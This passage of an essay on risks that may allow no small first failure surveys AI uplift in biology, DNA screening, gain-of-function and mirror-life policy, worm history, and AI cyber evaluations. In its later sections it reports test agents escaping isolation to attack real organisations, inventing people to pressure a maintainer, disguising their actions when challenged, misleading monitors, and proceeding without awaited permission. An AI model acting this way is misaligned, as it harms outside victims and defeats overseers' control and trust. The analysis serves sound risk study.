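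*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Working with a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus, and could retry each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

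The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

On the other measures, the AI group did slightly better. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step in 21 cases. Using a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest handicap or a substantial benefit.

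Over the eight weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 percent is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, with so few people finishing in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be an increase from 6.6 to about 12 percent. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, also notes that failures in both groups limited what the trial could show.

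The tasks also left out parts of a real project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the trial easier, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But a determined attacker would probably have more than eight weeks and wouldn't necessarily be a novice. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

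The age of the models is a bigger problem. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from work done entirely on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study from the same year in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The review infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is reasonable, but the laboratory trial and the computer-based study used different tasks and models, which may explain part of the gap.

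### How much protection do the practical barriers give?

Sceptics doubt that information was ever the main obstacle. *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that the practical work is also difficult. Laboratory work takes many steps, and most of them need equipment or materials from somebody else. Each purchase costs money and could attract attention, and several steps fail more than one time in ten even when skilled people do them. If a project had twenty steps that each failed one time in ten, the chance of completing them all at the first attempt would be about 12 percent. People can repeat a failed step, as the trial's participants did, but repeating it takes more time and money and increases the risk of discovery.

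Aum's failures support this argument, as does the trial in which more than nine in ten novices could not complete the sequence even with a free laboratory. The evidence against it was thin when the worry first became prominent. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and found them immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that focusing on AI may distract governments from older gaps in biosecurity.

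AI may lower some barriers more than others, though. Suppose a novice completes each of four steps half of the time, and a fifth, hands-on step only one time in twenty. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.3 percent. If AI help made the first four steps certain, the chance would rise sixteenfold, to 5 percent, but 95 percent of attempts would still fail at the hands-on step. The increase matters if many people try, or if some of them already have the hands-on skill, since AI might then supply the part they lack.

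There was a hint of this unevenness in the trial. The models guided people through procedures well but did badly where technical details had to be exactly right, and untrained participants could not tell which answers were wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors. The need for manual skill may be a more lasting obstacle, since people seem to learn it by watching, which would explain YouTube's popularity in the trial.

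The dispute is largely about which step is hardest, for which people, and whether AI makes that step easier. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* warns that the barriers are hard to identify. Matt Field reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that plenty of hurdles remain, but an expert in his article, highlighted by Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, expected the risk to be much greater within a year unless somebody intervened. I would put more weight on the laboratory evidence than on either side's intuition, but that evidence covers models that are now more than a year old.

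### A weakness that researchers found first

Companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI design tools could defeat those checks. They used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the screening software did not consistently catch them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop patches for it (*The Paraphrase Project*). Afterwards, the software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

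This complete cycle of trial and error did no harm. The researchers worked on computers, made none of the proteins, and fixed most of the problem before any known misuse. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data so that defenders could learn from the work sooner than attackers.

The study could be called a proxy test, a harmless experiment or simulation whose result people use as evidence about a dangerous event. Like other proxy tests, it leaves the real danger uncertain. Nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked as real proteins, so the 3 percent that the patched software missed could be a serious weakness or none at all. The software could also compare the variants with known proteins. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict which entirely new proteins are dangerous.

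### Asilomar and restraint that tests could lift

Biologists have held back from research several times before it caused an accident. In July 1974, a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until the hazards were better understood. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules in 1976.

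The evidence for restricting recombinant DNA experiments was almost entirely theoretical, since nobody had fallen ill. But the scientists could say what would change their minds, and the worst-case tests that Morone and Woodhouse described gave regulators a reason to loosen the rules. By the early 1980s, most of these experiments needed no special approval.

Asilomar is often the model for later proposals, but its organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The tests that reassured regulators concerned accidents, mostly with a weakened laboratory strain, so they could not show what a hostile person might do with the same techniques.

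### Gain-of-function research, from a pause to a ban

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, sometimes to find out which natural changes would make it more dangerous. The dispute over it intensified in 2011, when two teams reported that they had made bird flu spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Supporters hoped the work would help prevent a pandemic by improving surveillance and vaccines, but opponents thought it might cause one.

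In October 2014, after several mistakes at federal laboratories that year, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory had sent out a sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. These events were precursors, meaning that they completed some but not all of the steps of a possible catastrophe. They were good evidence that careful laboratories make mistakes, but not evidence of how likely an enhanced virus would be to cause a pandemic.

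The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after deciding that a new procedure for reviewing such projects case by case would be enough. Unlike the regulators who relaxed the recombinant DNA rules, it had no experiments showing that the feared harm was unlikely.

The U.S. government has since changed its position. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, makes the ban lasting and replaces the earlier policies. The policy lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of them, if the work could also seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that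 might fall into this class. Researchers whose work falls into it by accident must stop and report within 24 hours.

The policy addresses Wildavsky's complaint that there is always another hypothetical danger to rule out. Research has the "potential" for a listed outcome only if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This standard is vague, but it limits how remote a danger can be and still trigger the rules.

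It is harder to say what evidence would lift the ban. Better containment would not be enough, because the policy says a project's risk plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function work takes place, rather than explain how to do it safely. A researcher can argue that a project doesn't meet the definition of such work, and the White House must review the whole policy at least every four years. A footnote says reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition.

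Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and the attention to grey areas, since no list could cover everything biology might produce. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. Infectious disease experts object in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, the precaution itself increases the harm from some future epidemic, as Wildavsky would have expected.

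The ban also has large gaps. It applies only to federally funded work, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. It also generally permits research done purely on computers. A hostile group would not rely on federal funding, so the policy does not directly stop an attack, though it reduces the risk of accidents and perhaps the knowledge available to attackers.

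### Mirror life, where the first success may be too late

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would do the reverse. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

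In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors include Esvelt, from the gene drive dispute, and several people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The warning is somewhat more credible because some of them were arguing against their own research plans.

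The researchers argue that people, animals and plants might barely respond to mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. The bacteria could therefore persist outdoors and keep infecting new hosts. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The researchers admit that their analysis is uncertain, but say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

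They do not think containment solves the problem. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and somebody else could build a version without it. A small contained trial would also prove that the bacteria can be made and help others to make them.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) make the objection to trial and error in almost the same words. They argue that adjusting policy along the way gives little protection because there are few reliable early warnings, and that reacting afterwards is useless because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They want the United States to commit publicly to not building mirror life and to seek the same commitment from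 other scientific powers, especially China.

The sceptics' best argument is that mirror bacteria could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary life produces, which would slow their growth. A 2026 preprint, *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, examines whether they could establish themselves in nature at all. According to a reply posted on Hypothesis, a tool for annotating web pages, the preprint concludes that ecological dynamics "strongly limit" their ability to invade, but its own models allow an invasion once they include deaths from causes such as predation.

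The disagreement is about whether mirror bacteria would reproduce faster than they die, which they must do for their population to grow. Poor nutrition would slow their reproduction, and freedom from predators would lower their death rate. The reply is right that a model needs to include both effects, but it does not follow that the bacteria would spread everywhere. Which effect is larger may vary between environments such as soils, seas and bodies.

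Researchers can study how dangerous mirror life would be without building a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and they would lift the restriction on creating mirror organisms if compelling evidence showed that mirror life poses no extraordinary danger. Such evidence could come from ecology and immunology, but it is unclear how much would be compelling when the only direct test is to build the organism, which they want to prevent.

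In this case the burden of proof seems fair, because little is lost by waiting. The proposal would leave research on mirror molecules alone, and according to the paper, other methods can already make those molecules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this case with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Wildavsky's argument that people make technologies safer by using them is also weaker here, because the product has so little use.

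There is also time to act, since in 2024 the scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. But in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing", according to Science Focus, and that further progress could widen the range of people able to try. The hard part is deciding where to stop, because useful work on mirror molecules gradually supplies the parts for a mirror cell. Participants in a National Academies workshop (2026) described this as a "slippery slope". The new US policy already bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

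### Which biological harms fit the description

The answers differ a good deal from one biological harm to another:

| Harm | Could the first real case stay small? | What people can learn beforehand | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a non-contagious agent | Yes, and several have | A good deal, from past attacks and accidents | No, though one attack could still kill many people |
| Accident with a known contagious pathogen | Often, if doctors recognise it quickly | A good deal, from natural outbreaks and earlier escapes | Usually not |
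| Deliberate release of a known contagious pathogen | Possibly, but an attacker can cause many outbreaks at once | How the disease spreads and which treatments work | Partly |
| Release of a new or enhanced contagious pathogen | Possibly, but people may miss or misread the small cases | Something from natural pandemics and proxy tests, much less about the agent itself | Yes, if it spreads well and causes severe disease |
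| Creation of mirror bacteria | Perhaps not, if they escape and establish themselves | Something from mirror molecules and ecological models | Yes, if the warnings are right |

The last two rows depend on conditions that nobody has shown would hold for any particular future agent. A new pathogen might spread poorly, and mirror bacteria might starve. But waiting for a real example would be a poor way to find out in these cases.

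AI help with biological weapons should be considered separately from the harm itself. The first attack with a contagious pathogen may not be small, but researchers can measure in small, harmless trials whether a model makes people better at the necessary skills. They can repeat those trials as models improve, provided they do so before the models are in wide use. Researchers made one such measurement in the summer of 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since.

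## Are self-propagating cyber attacks such a harm?

Computer scientists have decades of worms to study and have timed some of them to the second, while biologists have very few deliberate epidemics to study. A worm looks like a strong candidate on the checklist for proposed harms because it spreads by itself, its author chooses when to release it, and nobody can recall it.

### Four worms and what people learned from them

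In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely on the internet. He seems to have meant it as an experiment, but a mistake in the program made it copy itself far more often than he intended. According to *Computer Security* (1989), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the worm infected up to 6,000 of the little more than 60,000 computers then on the internet within hours. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and security expert, told The Harvard Crimson (1988) that the worm had cost about $2 million in lost computer time and labour. The US government soon funded a permanent team to coordinate the response to such emergencies. A GAO official told a hearing covered by the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the owners of many internet computers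 had strengthened their security by the following summer.

In 2002 three researchers argued that a worm might take over the internet in as little as fifteen minutes, too fast for people to respond. Bradner (2003) recalls that their paper met with some scepticism. The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm, had doubled every 37 minutes. Slammer reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

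A working worm as fast as Slammer would almost never fail to take hold, unlike a disease that spreads unevenly, so defenders would get no small outbreaks to study. If the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, each one infects another about every 12 seconds on average (8.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Even if every owner unplugged an infected machine after one minute, it would already have infected about five others. Under the equations for outbreaks, with R near 5 and infection spread evenly across machines, a single introduction has less than a 1 percent chance of dying out.

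Slammer stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable machines (there were about 75,000) and clogged the networks it was using. The program contained nothing destructive, but IT World Canada reported that the congestion led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with elections. Rough commercial estimates put the loss at around $1 billion. Network operators blocked the traffic, and machine owners installed a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier. In 2004, after another fast worm, Microsoft began switching on the Windows firewall by default.

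WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom, appeared on 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not its specific target. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* reports that it affected 81 of 236 hospital trusts and 603 other NHS organisations, led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, and left five emergency departments unable to treat some patients. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm, which stopped it from locking more machines. The National Audit Office could not establish the cost to the NHS. The government later put it at £92 million, and estimates of the worldwide cost run to several billion dollars.

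NHS organisations had not followed security recommendations made before the WannaCry attack, according to BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack*. The NHS also had not rehearsed for a national cyber attack, so at first nobody knew who should lead the response, according to Digital Health News' *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report*. The government later paid for newer software and better monitoring.

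Six weeks after WannaCry, on 27 June, a worm called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian businesses to multinational companies within hours. It also demanded a ransom, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the US government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used the same weakness as WannaCry, but it also spread in ways that the patch did not prevent. Nobody found a global kill switch, so companies disconnected their networks and rebuilt them. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days, using essential records that had survived only because a power cut had taken its Ghana office offline. Afterwards many firms divided their networks and kept backups offline, and insurers narrowed their cover for attacks by states.

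Trial and error requires people to survive a mistake and learn from it, and worms therefore meet the first requirement better than the second. People survived all four worms and traced each to a technical cause, but they were slow to act on the lesson. Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all exploited weaknesses for which a patch already existed. Losses also rose from about $2 million to more than $10 billion as people came to depend on computers. The first worm cost little partly because little depended on the internet then, and anyone who tries a new method of attack today will do so on a much larger network.

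### What the worms don't show

The people who wrote these worms did not try to do as much damage as they could. GAO found that a few changes to Morris's program could have caused widespread damage and exposed sensitive information. Nicholas Weaver, who helped to analyse Slammer, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives. This looks like luck, but luck only partly explains why the harm was limited, because companies recovered even from NotPetya, which was destructive. Rebuilding erased computers is expensive but usually possible.

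A catastrophe would probably require several essential services to fail together and stay down. Hospitals can run on generators for a while if suppliers deliver fuel. Suppliers need working payment systems, and engineers need telephones and electricity to repair those systems. If power, hospitals and payments all failed, each failure would delay the repair of the others. Two weeks without any of the three might then do much more than fourteen times the damage of one day.

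Smaller disruptions have already occurred. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Most services returned within days. These events taught people a good deal about repair, but nobody was trying to obstruct repairs after the CrowdStrike update, and the Ukrainian attack affected only electricity in part of one country.

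An attacker can also prepare without causing any damage. In February 2024 US agencies announced that a Chinese state group had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure companies for at least five years. They believed the group planned to disrupt those companies in a crisis, which China denies. If the agencies are right, the attacker is waiting until a large attack would be useful, which is one of the ways a harm can lack a small first case. But the discovery gave defenders a warning that Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks did not, because it allowed them to look for the intruders and remove them before anybody was hurt.

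### What AI adds

Writing a successful worm takes skill, and so does breaking into a network and moving through it unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how much of this skill AI models have. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

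Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference between the two Mythos versions is weak evidence of improvement, because with only ten attempts each, equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished AISI's second simulation, which represents an industrial control system according to The Decoder, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence, since no earlier model had finished that simulation.

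Both simulated networks are easy targets. The model starts with access to the network, faces no security staff or the usual defensive software, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

The missing defenders could matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would get past the team about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32), so a model that now succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts would succeed in about one of nine. An attacker who can cheaply try a thousand companies might still accept those odds.

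Later results are consistent with this. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reported that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94 percent for the previous model. But Astra scored only 52 percent on challenges in evading detection, against 51 percent for its predecessor, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Models seem to have improved much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden.

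Governments had some warning of this, because people were already measuring rapid improvement in AI models. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though the estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes rapid improvement, but maintains that recent models are in line with long-term trends and did not make a sudden jump. Its example is a successful forecast of scores on a software engineering test, which is weak evidence of the pace in cyber security.

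Offensive cyber skill is also reaching more people. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues this and calls for tests with active defenders. AISI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. It cautions that the smaller lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jump as quickly.

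The simulations involve one network at a time, so none of this is evidence of an AI-driven worm, but it does suggest how one could differ from older worms. Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw. A program guided by a capable model might find different flaws in different machines, so a single patch would not stop it and it might not run out of victims so soon. But capable models need expensive hardware that most infected computers would lack. If the program relied on an AI company's servers instead, the company could cut it off. An open-weight model running on stolen data-centre capacity would escape both limits, and defenders would have to find it and shut it down.

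### When AI agents attacked real organisations

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and testers learned that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked real organisations while being tested on their cyber skills.

In the largest attack, between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

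On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Its later assessment, Anthropic (2026), adds a fourth. All the break-ins happened during exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

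Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that view. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different, unreleased model stopped during its run once it identified its target as real. In most replays, however, that model carried on, so Anthropic suspects that the original restraint may have been "a lucky outcome".

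AISI found its own case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure their full ability, so the agents had not escaped. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and AISI found no resulting harm. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

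These incidents led to changes that cost the developers time and money:

- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August 2026, and by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026) held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It also introduced monitors that can block an action as it happens, and set security requirements for its testing partners.
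- AISI now treats internet access as something its researchers must justify each time. It is adding live monitoring and checking that agents can actually solve the tasks they receive, because it found that some agents had wrongly concluded that the only solution lay outside the exercise.

### Whether the lessons held

Trial and error requires somebody to notice the mistake, and at Anthropic nobody did for a long time. The earliest of the four incidents took place in January 2026 but was the last to be discovered. All four involved the same partner and an internet connection that should have been closed, so a fairly simple repair might have prevented the other three if anybody had noticed the first. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

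Organisations were also slow to learn from each other's incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. They had open internet access, which AISI had once judged an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough. A public report of agents attacking a real company should stop similar tests the same day, even though four days is very little time to change a laboratory's practice. A private testing company disclosed a similar incident soon after AISI, as CyberScoop reported.

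Some evidence suggests that models are improving. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a later analysis of AISI's incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the record, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but not that the problem has been solved. Anthropic itself doubts how well a simulation predicts what a model would do on the real internet.

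In a related test, AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that month that Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that some of the outside tests described in OpenAI's own documentation had similar results, including fake identities and agents that asked for permission and then went ahead without waiting for an answer. Socket sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but it was describing OpenAI's published findings. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepted that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other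 settings.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

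The September incident was much less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's response was much broader, as should happen when a company learns by trial and error. But the same kind of barrier failed about ten weeks after the first attack, even though OpenAI had strong reason to fix it, so the company had become better at responding to escapes without yet being able to prevent them.

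### Affordable warnings, or luck about what the agents wanted?

An optimist can point out that nobody died in these incidents and the damage was limited. Developers learned that their isolation was weak, that their monitors had gaps, and that a model's written reasoning can mislead the people and programs checking it. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. This showed the problem more clearly than any theoretical argument had. Before the summer, there were few real examples of AI systems breaking out and deceiving strangers, but now there are several, with records that outsiders can study.

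On a pessimistic reading, the incidents stayed small because of the goals the agents happened to be pursuing, and agents with the same access but a different goal might have done far more harm. OpenAI's agents were trying to understand a scoring program, while Anthropic's and AISI's were trying to solve an exercise. None of the published accounts describes an agent trying to do as much damage as possible, or a program that kept copying itself from one victim to the next.

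The agents' misbehaviour served their assigned tasks because developers train agents to complete such tasks, so calling this luck is a slight overstatement. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide the evidence. In AISI's worst case, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in a later AISI study, Mythos 5 would agree that an attack was harmful and then proceed anyway, even after researchers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. An agent with a narrow aim can still do a great deal of damage if it ignores the harm it causes along the way.

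No limit planned for these exercises kept the mistakes small. OpenAI and Anthropic had relied on isolating the agents to limit the size of any error, and the isolation failed. AISI had accepted internet access as a risk, and a maintainer and a general security alarm limited the effects. People learned from these small errors, but the incidents are poor evidence that the next error will also be small.

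If a criminal or a government deliberately gave a model a destructive aim, the narrowness of its aims would offer no protection. The agents in these tests ran without the filters that developers normally put on public models. Anthropic says those filters would have blocked its three main incidents. The filters are a safeguard for models that stay on a developer's servers, but they do much less for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can try to remove them.

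### Which cyber harms belong to the class

An ordinary worm is not a first-occurrence catastrophe. Some worms have cost little and others a great deal, but people recovered each time. Cyber attacks are also generally easier to recover from than disease outbreaks, because people can disconnect a machine, wipe it and restore it from a backup, whereas deaths are permanent. People can also send a patch around the world in hours, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

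A long attack on power, hospitals and payments together is a better candidate. An adversary could prepare it quietly, and governments can learn little from the existing small cases about failures that last for weeks. They can still learn about parts of it through exercises, deliberate shutdowns of individual systems and the study of intrusions, so it only partly belongs to the class, much like the deliberate release of a known disease. Its likelihood is very uncertain. Few attackers would gain from it outside a war, and a state that launched one might suffer too if it depended on the same global networks.

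AI makes this record less reassuring. It gives more people the skill to attack, it may let a worm keep spreading after any one flaw is patched, and some AI agents have already attacked strangers without being asked to. For now, the evidence shows that models can take over weakly defended networks but still fail against the best defended ones. Most cyber harms therefore fall outside the class of harms whose first occurrence would be catastrophic today, but there would be more exceptions if models became much better at staying hidden while defenders continued to leave known weaknesses open for months.

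## What can be learned about a harm that has not yet happened?

The third step of the objection is that other ways of learning are too weak to replace experience. Statisticians, engineers and physicists have often had to estimate the risk of disasters that had never happened, and some of their estimates can now be compared with what happened later. The simplest method is to count how often an activity has gone well.

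### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every trial of an activity has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all go well is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the largest p reasonably compatible with a clean record to be the value that would make such a record only 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only death rates above 3 percent.

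By the same rule, a developer would need about 30,000 releases without the harm to show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 per release. At one release a month, that would take 2,500 years.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. After 100 trials without a failure, someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next trial at about 1 percent. Another standard starting assumption gives half that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point to this kind of conflict and recommend using whatever else is known about the risk. For example, we should assign a higher chance of disaster to a model that can break into networks than to a new spelling checker with an equally clean record.

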